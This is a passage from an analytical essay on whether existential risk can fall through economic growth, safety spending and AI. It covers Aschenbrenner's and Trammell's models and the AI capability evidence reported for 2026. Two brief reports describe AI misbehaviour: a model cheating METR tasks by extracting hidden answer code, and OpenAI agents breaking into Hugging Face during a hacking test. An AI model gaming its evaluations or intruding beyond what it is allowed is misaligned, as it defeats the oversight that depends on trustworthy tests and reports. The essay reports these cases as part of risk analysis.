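The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turned this argument into a model, and Aschenbrenner (2020) reached the same main conclusions in a later version. The hazard rate in the model is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β).

C is the world's total output of consumption goods. H is the total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls, laboratory protection and non-proliferation treaties. δ̄ is a constant. A 1% increase in consumption raises the hazard rate by about ε%, and a 1% increase in safety output lowers it by about β%.

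If both outputs grow equally fast, risk rises whenever ε is larger than β. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. With those values, if both outputs grew by 3% a year, the hazard rate would grow by 0.3% a year and double about every 230 years. A society that always spent the same share of its income on safety would then be certain to destroy itself eventually.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β, because existential risk seems to have risen along with output over the past century, while the share spent on safety probably hasn't fallen. This evidence is weak because he found no good data on safety spending, and because a handful of inventions account for most of the rise in risk.

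### Why richer people would spend more on safety

An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists use a number called γ to measure how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves that value. If γ is 1.5, the same doubling cuts it by about two thirds. Studies of asset prices and of how much people choose to work mostly suggest that γ is above 1.

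When γ is above 1, the value of staying alive grows faster than income. Suppose somebody consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000. If γ is 1.5 and their consumption quadruples to $80,000, the value of a year of life rises tenfold, to $800,000. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the data seem consistent with models in which societies come to put safety ahead of growth. However, an earlier model of this kind, by Charles Jones, concerns individual deaths rather than extinction.

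This makes the hazard rate follow an upside-down U. While people are poor, they badly want more consumption and have less to lose, so they accept dangerous technologies and the hazard rate climbs. As they grow richer, more consumption adds little to their lives and they would lose more in a catastrophe. They move workers and scientists into safety, at first too slowly to stop the rise, and later fast enough to reverse it. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops. The existential risk Kuznets curve would explain why there might be a time of perils, and it doesn't require anyone to care about distant generations.

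Whether the risk falls far enough depends on γ and on the gap between ε and β.

| Effect of growth on risk | If the share spent on safety is fixed | If society chooses the best share |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Risk falls towards zero, and lasting survival is possible | The same |
| ε moderately above β | Risk grows without limit, and catastrophe is certain | Lasting survival is possible if γ is above 1, but not otherwise |
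| ε far above β | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

The dividing line is at γ = 1 because giving up 1% of consumption for safety lowers a person's wellbeing by an amount proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is now consumption per person. If γ is above 1, this loss shrinks towards zero as people grow richer, while the value they place on the future levels off. They therefore keep paying for smaller and smaller reductions in risk. At γ = 1.5, the hazard rate eventually halves each time consumption per person quadruples.

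In the bottom row of the table, safety technology can't improve fast enough even if nearly everyone works on it. This happens when (ε − β)/β exceeds the long-run ratio of growth in output per person to growth in population, which other economists put between 0.5 and 2. With Aschenbrenner's values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, (ε − β)/β is 0.33, so humanity has a chance. If β were 0.25, it would be 0.6, and humanity would be doomed if the growth ratio were at the low end of the estimates. Nobody can measure β to within 0.05, or show that it will stay the same when the technology changes. The model is therefore a good reason to think risk could fall as people grow richer, but only a weak reason to think it will.

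Aschenbrenner also sets aside one existential risk, the irreversible spread of authoritarian rule, which growing wealth might even encourage by making surveillance cheaper.

### When risk depends on the level of technology

Aschenbrenner later rebuilt the model with Philip Trammell, an Oxford economist who had supervised the original paper. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) starts with a world that has no safety policy. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and growth moves humanity from one level to the next.

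Suppose technology has to pass through three stages before it reaches one with practically no risk. Each stage lasts fifty years, and the hazard rates are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% a year. Added up over all 150 years, these rates come to 25%, which gives humanity a 78% chance of getting through. If all technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the total falls to 12.5% and the chance rises to 88%. But thirty years from now, people on the fast path would face a hazard rate of 0.3% instead of the 0.1% they would have faced on the slow path, and they might well conclude that speeding up had been a mistake.

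Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". If technology stopped for good in the first stage, the hazard rate would stay at 0.1% a year, giving humanity a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years and no chance of lasting forever.

The slogan overstates the result, which holds only if a safe stage exists. Without one, catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows, and faster growth may bring it sooner. The result also requires every technology that affects risk to speed up together, so it doesn't cover faster progress in AI alone, or in virology but not vaccines.

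Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety, and simulate the result. In their example the hazard rate is

δ = 0.00012 × A × x²,

where A is the consumption that technology makes possible and x is the share of it that people actually consume. A grows by 2% a year. If A doubles and people keep their consumption the same, x halves and so does the risk.

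The simulation starts in 1949, and its parameters are chosen so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today. The rate peaks around 2049 at a little under 0.2% and then declines. In the simulation, humanity's chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65%.

But the decline is very slow. With these numbers, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. It would take roughly 3,000 years to reach 1 in a million per century, the level needed for a safe million years. By then, consumption would have to be more than ten billion times higher than at the peak. If growth stopped when consumption was a thousand times higher, the risk would stay at about 0.4% per century, and humanity would probably die out within a few tens of thousands of years. So even in a model that favours this route, it nearly eliminates the risk only if growth continues far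 beyond anything people have reason to expect.

Accelerating growth also helps only a little. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Patience has a larger effect. If people discounted the future at 1% a year instead of 2%, the long-run hazard rate would be about 43% lower at any given date, as large a reduction as 140 years of growth would achieve.

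### When risk comes from experiments

Inventing things may be dangerous in itself. A laboratory might release a new virus, or a new AI might be dangerous as soon as somebody switches it on. Suppose humanity will carry out ten dangerous experiments over the next century, with a cumulative risk of 10%. Doing them in fifty years instead would halve the period of exposure but raise the hazard rate during those years.

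- If the hazard rate doubles, the cumulative risk is still 10%, and speed makes no difference.
- If it quadruples, perhaps because overworked staff make more mistakes, the cumulative risk rises to 20%.
- If it rises by only half, perhaps because the laboratories share precautions, the cumulative risk falls to 7.5%.

Stopping after five experiments would halve the risk even in the case where speed makes no difference to it. If all risk came from experiments, permanent stagnation would be the safest path.

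Faster growth would look better if a planner paid for safety, because more dangerous experiments would lead to more spending on precautions. But as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, this result depends partly on the convenient assumption that one precaution protects against all the experiments under way. Testing waste water for new viruses roughly fits that assumption, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

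In a later version with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog commentary, this rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

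Suppose existing weapons add 10% to cumulative risk at the normal speed of progress, and experiments add 5%. Doubling the speed would cut the risk from weapons to 5% and raise the risk from experiments to 10%.

| Speed of progress | Risk from existing weapons | Risk from experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Normal | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 1.4 times normal | 7.1% | 7% | 14.1% |
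| Twice normal | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Four times normal | 2.5% | 20% | 22.5% |

The best speed here is about 1.4 times normal, but it would be about 0.7 times normal if weapons added 5% and experiments 10%. So even if the growth rate that minimises risk is positive, it may be lower than the present rate. The 2PM commentary misses this when it advises against slowing down at all. The 2024 paper also warns explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

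### Does consumption cause the risks people fear?

In Aschenbrenner's original model, producing more goods raises the risk. This fits climate change fairly well but fits engineered pandemics and AI badly, since one working recipe for a virus can create the risk however much people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of their model, and they believe the current one, in which risk depends on technology, withstands his criticism. They agree with him that writers had mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it.

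Even with technology in the equation, it is unclear how much of the risk comes from discovering things and how much from living with them. A reader of leopold's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post that announced Aschenbrenner's draft, suggested that halting growth might cut existential risk from around 20% to around 1% per century, because nobody would build dangerous AI. Trammell replied that the 20% included risk from inventions expected later in the century. He guessed that if the current rate were 1% per century, stopping research would lower it only to about 0.8%, since most of it came from existing arsenals and an unstable climate.

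Both could be right, because stopping research might do little to lower this year's hazard rate but prevent most of the century's risk, if that risk lies in inventions nobody has made yet. The remaining 1% or so per century would eventually be fatal unless people kept improving safety while everything else stopped advancing. The models' example of permanent stagnation doesn't include that combination.

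Timing is a harder problem for the argument from wealth. The same reader pointed out that the original graphs cover many centuries, while people worried about AI usually think in decades. If a dangerous AI arrives within fifty years, a fall in risk three centuries later won't help. AI could also speed up growth, and at 30% a year instead of 2%, the 3,000-year decline would take about 200 years. But that relies on people having already built a very capable AI safely, so the safety would no longer come from ordinary wealth.

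### Can safety spending itself be dangerous?

Safety goods in these models only reduce risk. Real safety work can also increase it, through laboratory leaks or, if Nielsen is right, through alignment research that brings superintelligence sooner. A dollar of safety spending then buys less protection on average, which means a lower β in Aschenbrenner's equation. A small fall in β can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible.

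A sensible planner would drop the dangerous projects and pay for protective ones, like clean air, instead. This answers the objection when people can tell the dangerous projects from the protective ones, but it doesn't help much when the safest way to study a danger is to create a little of it.

### Public goods and rivalry

The planner in these models acts for everybody, but no such planner exists. Safety from extinction is a public good, since a country that pays for it also protects countries that don't.

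Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and is worth $1 trillion to the world. A country that receives 4% of the benefit gains only $40 billion, so it won't pay for the measure alone. If growth triples the value people put on safety, the country gains $120 billion and will pay. Rising wealth can therefore get the measure funded, but only after a long delay.

The delay would make survival much less likely in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If the world consisted of 25 equal countries, each counting only its own benefit, and the paper's other numbers were unchanged, safety spending would start about 120 years later and the hazard rate would peak at nearly 2% a year. The hazard rate would still eventually fall, as the Kuznets curve predicts, but humanity probably wouldn't survive that long. The chance of surviving forever would drop from 65% to about 1%.

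Shulman goes further in a comment quoted under leopold's post, arguing that treating policy as one collective decision assumes away nearly all of the problem. A united humanity would spend nothing on fighting nuclear wars, so it would have no nuclear arsenals. It would have prepared for Covid after earlier coronaviruses, and nobody would rush to build a dangerous AI for fear that a competitor might build one first. Such a world could be both rich and safe. In the actual world, a government that fears conquest may accept a risk of global catastrophe however rich its citizens are.

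Rivalry is worse than an ordinary public goods problem because growth gives people more to lose from being conquered as well as from extinction, and lets their government afford more weapons. Greater patience might not solve this. Voters who cared about the next thousand years would pay far more for safety, but they might also care more about whose religion or political system controlled those years, and so compete harder.

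Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, and give a simple example. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so that the hazard rate is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the risks add up to a finite sum and humanity may survive. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, they add up without limit and catastrophe is certain, because safety doesn't speed up with technology. Treaties may have the same problem, since negotiating one can take a decade however fast laboratories work.

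Shulman's objection seems to me the strongest of these, but it is consistent with a more modest conclusion, that growing wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety wherever they can agree to pay together.

### What to look for

If this route were working, spending on safety should be growing faster than income. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, about a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it omits the cost of regulation and work that also serves other purposes. Even so, Aschenbrenner's simulation has about 5% of workers producing safety today. In the later simulation, society gives up about a quarter of its potential consumption within 25 years of the peak and about 70% within a century, a change that would be easy to recognise.

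Higher safety spending isn't enough to show that the risk will fall, since in Aschenbrenner's model spending rises for a long time while the risk is still rising. Another sign would be specific dangers shrinking while the technology behind them improves. For example, DNA synthesis might get cheaper every year while fewer people are able to order the parts of a dangerous virus. A third sign would be that when research in a dangerous field suddenly speeds up, the budgets, inspections and rules that cover it expand within months, even if no accident has happened.

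The strongest evidence would be two wealthy, hostile governments each giving up a weapon or delaying a powerful AI, letting the other side check, and keeping to the agreement even when one of them could gain by breaking it. Clean air at home is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that rich voters will pay for their own comfort.

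## Listing what an AI would have to do, and how capable that requires it to be

Prevention and wealth could each lower existential risk a good deal, but neither seems able to bring it close to zero alone. People who expect the risk to nearly disappear usually rely on advanced technology, especially AI, to remove the rest. The claim that AI will make humanity safe is easier to judge if we list the jobs an AI would have to do, then ask what is missing for each one today and how capable a system must be to supply it.

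The most useful short list comes from Shulman, in the comment where he forecast that the catastrophe rate would approach zero within a few centuries. He gives seven reasons:

1. Wealth and technology make humanity immune to natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation, used everywhere, stop biological threats.
3. Advanced technology protects neutral countries from nuclear winter.
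4. Cheap local production shortens supply chains, so industry can regrow after a disruption.
5. Space settlement keeps a disaster in one place from reaching everybody.
6. Aligned AI blocks threats from misaligned AI, and many other threats.
7. Advanced technology makes stable policies possible. His example is a system of AI police that enforces a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

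Shulman offers these as grounds for a forecast and doesn't say how capable the AI would have to be. Only the last two mention AI. If we read all seven as tasks, we can see which still need an invention and which only need funding.

Four levels of AI are enough for this purpose. Tools help people forecast, negotiate and detect threats, but people still do the work. Automated researchers do expert research unaided, from choosing the question to checking the answer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, so with enough robots it could run industries and institutions. Superintelligence is the highest level.

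| Job | What is mainly missing | Lowest level that could supply it (inferred) | What that level would leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity to natural disasters | Money, stored food, building | Tools, or no AI at all | Preventing large eruptions |
| Barriers to biological threats | Testing, manufacturing, adoption | Automated researchers | Farmland and wild ecosystems |
| Protecting neutral countries from nuclear winter | Food factories tested at scale | Automated researchers | The war itself |
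| Local production | Know-how now spread over thousands of firms, and compact machines | AGI with robots | Raw materials a region lacks |
| Space settlement | Self-sufficient industry away from Earth | AGI with robots | Threats that can travel between settlements |
| Aligned AI blocking misaligned AI | Reliable alignment, and superior resources | The level of the strongest misaligned AI | Harm by people who control aligned AI |
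| Stable enforced policies | Political agreement, inspection, enforcement | Tools for inspection, AGI for enforcement | The agreement |

The levels in the third column are inferences, since Shulman assigns none. A level is listed if an AI at that level could remove the main obstacle, which is a much lower bar than showing that the remaining risk is tiny. If the seven jobs had to share a total risk of 1 in a million per century equally, each could leave a risk of only about 1 in 7 million.

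### Why the jobs need different levels of AI

Protecting people from natural disasters requires the least from AI. Surveys have nearly dealt with the threat from the largest asteroids, and the main danger from a huge eruption is hunger. A person can live on about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so five years of food for eight billion people comes to roughly 8.8 billion tonnes. At $250 a tonne, this would cost $2.2 trillion, or about 2% of one year's world output. Finding that much grain is harder than paying for it, because it equals about three world cereal harvests. If people set aside a twentieth of every harvest, it would take sixty years to store that much. AI tools might give better warning of eruptions or help manage the stocks more cheaply, but they wouldn't change these figures much.

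Biological threats arguably require a less capable AI, because physical barriers against them already exist. But the AI would still have to solve research problems, since nobody knows how well those barriers work across a whole society, or how to quickly make a medicine against a pathogen designed to resist existing medicines. Mirror bacteria might require a more capable AI, because no known barrier protects farmland.

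Protection from nuclear winter has a similar gap, because nobody has yet tried to expand production of resilient foods at the necessary speed. Automated researchers could design the factories and plan how to convert paper mills, and people could do the construction before a war. If the conversion had to happen in the few months after a war started, it might take AGI and a large stock of robots. Shulman claims immunity only for neutral countries. Their survival would prevent extinction, but it would prevent permanent collapse only if they could rebuild industry without the countries that fought.

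Local production would let them do so. A modern chip factory depends on materials and machines from many countries, and much of the relevant knowledge is in the heads of its suppliers' staff. An automated researcher could write that knowledge down. Running mines, refineries and machine shops in every region is a much larger job, so it is listed in the table as requiring AGI. That rating may be too high, because recovery doesn't require the newest technology. A region that could make its own steel, fertiliser and simple electronics would probably avoid unrecoverable collapse.

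Space settlement needs the same kind of industry in a harsher environment. People might manage it without AGI, but it would probably take centuries. Settlements on other planets would survive an asteroid impact or an epidemic on Earth, but they would offer much less protection against a hostile AI, which could reach them by radio.

An aligned AI that has to block misaligned ones must be as capable as the strongest system that somebody might build or lose control of, so the requirement rises as the technology improves. If all countries stopped short of superintelligence, the defending AI would not need to be superintelligent. Otherwise it would probably have to be.

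The AI would also have to defeat rogue systems almost every time. If one dangerous rogue system appears each year, keeping the total risk over a century to 1 in a million means that each of the hundred can have at most a 1 in 100 million chance of success. The argument for expecting such good odds is that once aligned systems have filled the solar system, a new rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no spare resources to grow with. Today, by contrast, a rogue AI might copy itself and build up its own industry almost unopposed, because the solar system has room for vastly more AI systems and robots than now exist. This argument is fairly convincing for a slow contest over energy and territory, but less so for weapons that need to succeed only once, such as an engineered disease.

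Stable policies require political agreement and a way to enforce it. AI could help inspectors detect violations and help others stop them. How such enforcement might stay reliable for centuries is a separate question. But no level of AI capability would produce the agreement itself, unless whoever controls the AI imposes it.

The jobs that need the least capable AI also remove the least risk. On Ord's figures, doing the first three jobs perfectly would eliminate the risk from natural hazards, pandemics of every kind and nuclear war, but existential risk over a century would fall only from 17.8% to 14.9%. Most of the remaining risk comes from unaligned AI and from dangers nobody has foreseen. Local production and space settlement might reduce some of it, but the case for getting close to zero depends mainly on aligned AI and enforced policies, and those are the jobs for which it's least clear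 how capable the AI would have to be.

### Proposals for the lower levels

The research organisation Forethought has made the most detailed case for starting with tools. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes three groups of tools.

Epistemic tools would help people see dangers coming. They include AI forecasters, systems that check facts or rate the reliability of other systems, and AI that helps with moral and philosophical questions. If rival governments trusted the same forecaster because of its track record, they might at least agree about what was likely to happen.

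Coordination tools would help people reach and keep agreements. Automated negotiators could search a huge number of possible deals for one that everybody prefers, using confidential information that the parties would never show each other. An AI arms inspector could report violations without leaking any other secrets. Existing inspections often fail because governments fear such leaks. A government may refuse to let a rival's experts into its laboratories even when it has nothing forbidden to hide.

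The third group is aimed at particular risks. Forethought suggests automating AI safety research, improving information security so that thieves can't copy powerful models, and using AI to screen DNA orders and detect new pathogens.

Forethought accepts that companies will build many of these tools anyway, but argues that small changes in timing could still matter if they make a remedy arrive before the dangerous capability it addresses instead of after. The speed-up may be only weeks or months for the most profitable applications, but years for neglected ones. People can speed up a tool's development by collecting training data, writing tests for developers to work towards, persuading companies to give it computing power, or removing obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. They can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually requires many others to agree.

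An invented example shows why the obstacles outside AI deserve more attention than they usually get. An AI that can design dangerous viruses appears in month 24, and a tool that reliably detects orders for the DNA needed to make them appears in month 27. If each month of the gap adds 0.5 percentage points to cumulative risk, the gap adds 1.5 points, and having the tool three months earlier would remove all of it. But if DNA companies take 18 months to install the tool, the gap grows to 21 months and adds 10.5 points. Having the tool three months earlier would then remove only 1.5 points, while cutting installation time to six months would remove 6.

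Forethought also describes how its own tools could do harm. Better coordination might help a small group seize power and keep it. Tools that let people make unbreakable commitments could start a race to threaten others first, or lock in humanity's choices before people are wise enough to make them. Unbreakable agreements would be good for banning bioweapons but terrible if they made a bad constitution permanent.

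Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* describes the proposal as a version of Buterin's d/acc specialised to AI. The proposal shares d/acc's main weakness, which is that useful tools don't necessarily make the total risk low. Forethought argues only that tools would help people through a dangerous period, and it recommends that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk concentrate on them now.

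The main argument about automated researchers comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They note that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort at first, because AI contributes so little of it. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, total effort starts to grow at a rate closer to AI's, and they think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

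*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also estimates how fast the best models are improving. The computing power used to train them was growing about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Improvements after training added roughly another factor of three a year, as the AI company Anthropic informally estimated. Together these act like a more than thirtyfold yearly increase in training computation. According to the paper's summary, a century of progress in a decade doesn't require AI to improve itself, and progress would be very rapid even if computing power soon stopped growing, provided that AI can really substitute for human researchers.

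A century of research would provide most of what is missing for the biological and nuclear winter tasks, and perhaps much of the engineering for local production. But it would also create new dangers. The last century produced the atomic bomb as well as penicillin, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a compressed century of research to bring new weapons of mass destruction as well as cures.

### Where AI systems stood in late 2026

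By late 2026, AI systems were useful tools and had begun to do parts of a researcher's job, but nobody had shown that they could do expert research on their own across most fields.

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on METR's original tasks doubled about every four months. These tasks were mostly self-contained software work with a clear right answer, so an AI with a ten-hour horizon can't necessarily replace somebody for ten hours.

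High scores have also become hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. This matters for every job in the table that involves guarding something, because people can't rely on an AI inspector that has learned to cheat on tests of its inspections.

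In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two that required judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Automated researchers would need to be able to design useful tests, and some of Forethought's epistemic tools would need to be able to evaluate arguments.

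Results are equally uneven inside AI companies. The November 2026 update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Human direction matters because agents working alone still failed at most tasks that would take a person half a day or more.

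In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes a harsher view of such data. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI could handle only tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the METR chart showed four hours for a leading model early in 2026. The OpenAI figure already allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

Naam is right that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but his standard of 80% success is demanding when mistakes are easy to find. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts 84% of the time, though the true figure would be lower because real attempts often fail for the same reason. A researcher who can recognise the right answer needs only one success. Naam's standard is too lenient when nobody can easily check the answer, such as when an AI reports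 that a foreign laboratory is harmless.

There is less evidence outside software. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12% on a test of professional work in fields including biology, materials science, hardware design and law. This suggests that success in coding hasn't yet carried over to the fields that biosecurity and local production depend on. They built the test to be hard, though, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of these jobs.

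Some people at OpenAI think AGI has arrived or nearly arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes its president, Greg Brockman, who suggested that history might date AGI to about the time of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to it. The organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. An AI that could run industries and institutions would need many abilities that puzzles don't test.

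### Has AI begun to speed itself up?

If AI could improve itself without human help, it might move through the levels in the table very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says the company had not reached that point. In September, Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

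Independent evidence followed in November from METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

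METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls this number very uncertain. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

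People still do the central work of developing AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes researchers who remain in control and use AI mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

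Acceleration is self-sustaining only if each advance speeds up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into ten years, barring physical limits. If each takes 10% more time than the one before, progress continues but slows down. Progress could double in speed once and then follow either path.

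The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, though she didn't work on the report or see the redacted parts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report much the same way. METR is more cautious. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months and considers even faster acceleration a significant risk, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in its current view. So by late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, but no demonstration that the process would sustain itself.

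### Building, testing and consent

A more intelligent AI doesn't speed up every part of a job. If a new protective technology would take ten years to design, six to manufacture and install, and four to test and approve, an AI that does the design work a hundred times faster cuts the total from 20 years to 10.1. A superintelligence that designed it instantly would save only another five weeks.

The same limit appears inside AI research, which ought to be unusually easy to automate. Cotra works out how much faster researchers must be if AI has doubled overall progress. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each contributed half of the earlier growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour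 and experiments matter equally, and progress in algorithms is proportional to

L^0.5 × E^0.5,

where L is research labour and E is computing power for experiments. With E unchanged, tripling progress requires nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In fields where experiments are slower, labour probably matters less. If labour's exponent were 0.2, ten times as much labour would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.6. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't use the formula, but they also expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development.

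Human decisions may be slower still. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American regulator met to discuss a Covid vaccine nearly a month after the company announced its trial results, partly because the rules require 15 days' public notice. They also imagine the past century's technology arriving ten times faster while people think at their usual speed, as if everybody had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

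More capable AI would shorten some of these delays. Robots could build factories that build more robots, simulations could replace some experiments, and many trials could run at once. A superintelligence might also find designs that need less building. But it can't observe in a week whether a lamp damages people's eyes over ten years, and if a government wants its citizens' consent to a surveillance treaty, an AI can't get that consent just by thinking faster.

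The delays do little to weaken Shulman's forecast, since twenty years is short compared with a few centuries. They matter much more to anyone who hopes that AI will end the danger as soon as it arrives. At the average rate implied by Ord's estimate, about 0.18% a year, a twenty-year wait adds about 3.6 percentage points to cumulative risk. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave every problem to a future superintelligence, because some dangers will arrive before it does and some agreements, such as a promise to share power, are possible only while nobody knows who will be strongest.

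### Attackers get the same AI

An AI that can design a vaccine can probably help design a virus, and one that finds weaknesses in a power grid can help repair or exploit them. A list of jobs that counts only what defenders gain will therefore make near-elimination look too easy. Protection from natural disasters doesn't have this problem, because better AI doesn't make volcanoes more dangerous. But barriers to disease, defence against rogue AI and treaty enforcement all face opponents who improve too.

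Those opponents may include the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reports that the work its researchers put into safety and alignment grew faster after this incident, and was 77% higher in September than in January.

Defenders usually have more money and computing power than attackers, and the companies that build the strongest models can use them before anyone else. METR's evidence from Anthropic, for example, covered three internal models more capable than any the public had seen. An attacker without access to such models has to wait until a rival company releases one, a copy becomes freely available or someone steals one.

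The value of this head start depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. In the example of the virus-designing AI, attackers can use the dangerous AI from month 24, while the screening tool is ready in month 27 and working everywhere by month 45. If the developer guards its AI well enough to keep attackers from getting an equivalent system until month 36, the gap shrinks from 21 months to nine, which reduces the risk as much as installing the tool a year sooner would. Keeping attackers out for another nine months would close the gap without making the defenders' AI any more capable.

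Good security may be harder to achieve than a better model. Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal by the time AI doubles the pace of the company's research. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already reached that pace by November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold.

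## Comparing proposals for the least capable AI that would suffice

If rivals keep building stronger AI, blocking the dangerous systems takes an AI at least as strong. Whether a weaker AI would suffice depends largely on whether rivalry can be avoided. Bostrom argues that today's technology would be enough if humanity acted as one. Yudkowsky thinks somebody would need an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), hopes that many institutions can achieve the same result together, without any of them overpowering the rest.

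### What a wise singleton could do with modest means

"Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest-level decision-maker able to prevent threats to itself. A democratic world government and an AI dictator would both qualify. Bostrom says in *What is a singleton?* (2006) that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, but that a good one could solve coordination problems that may be impossible to solve while many independent powers remain.

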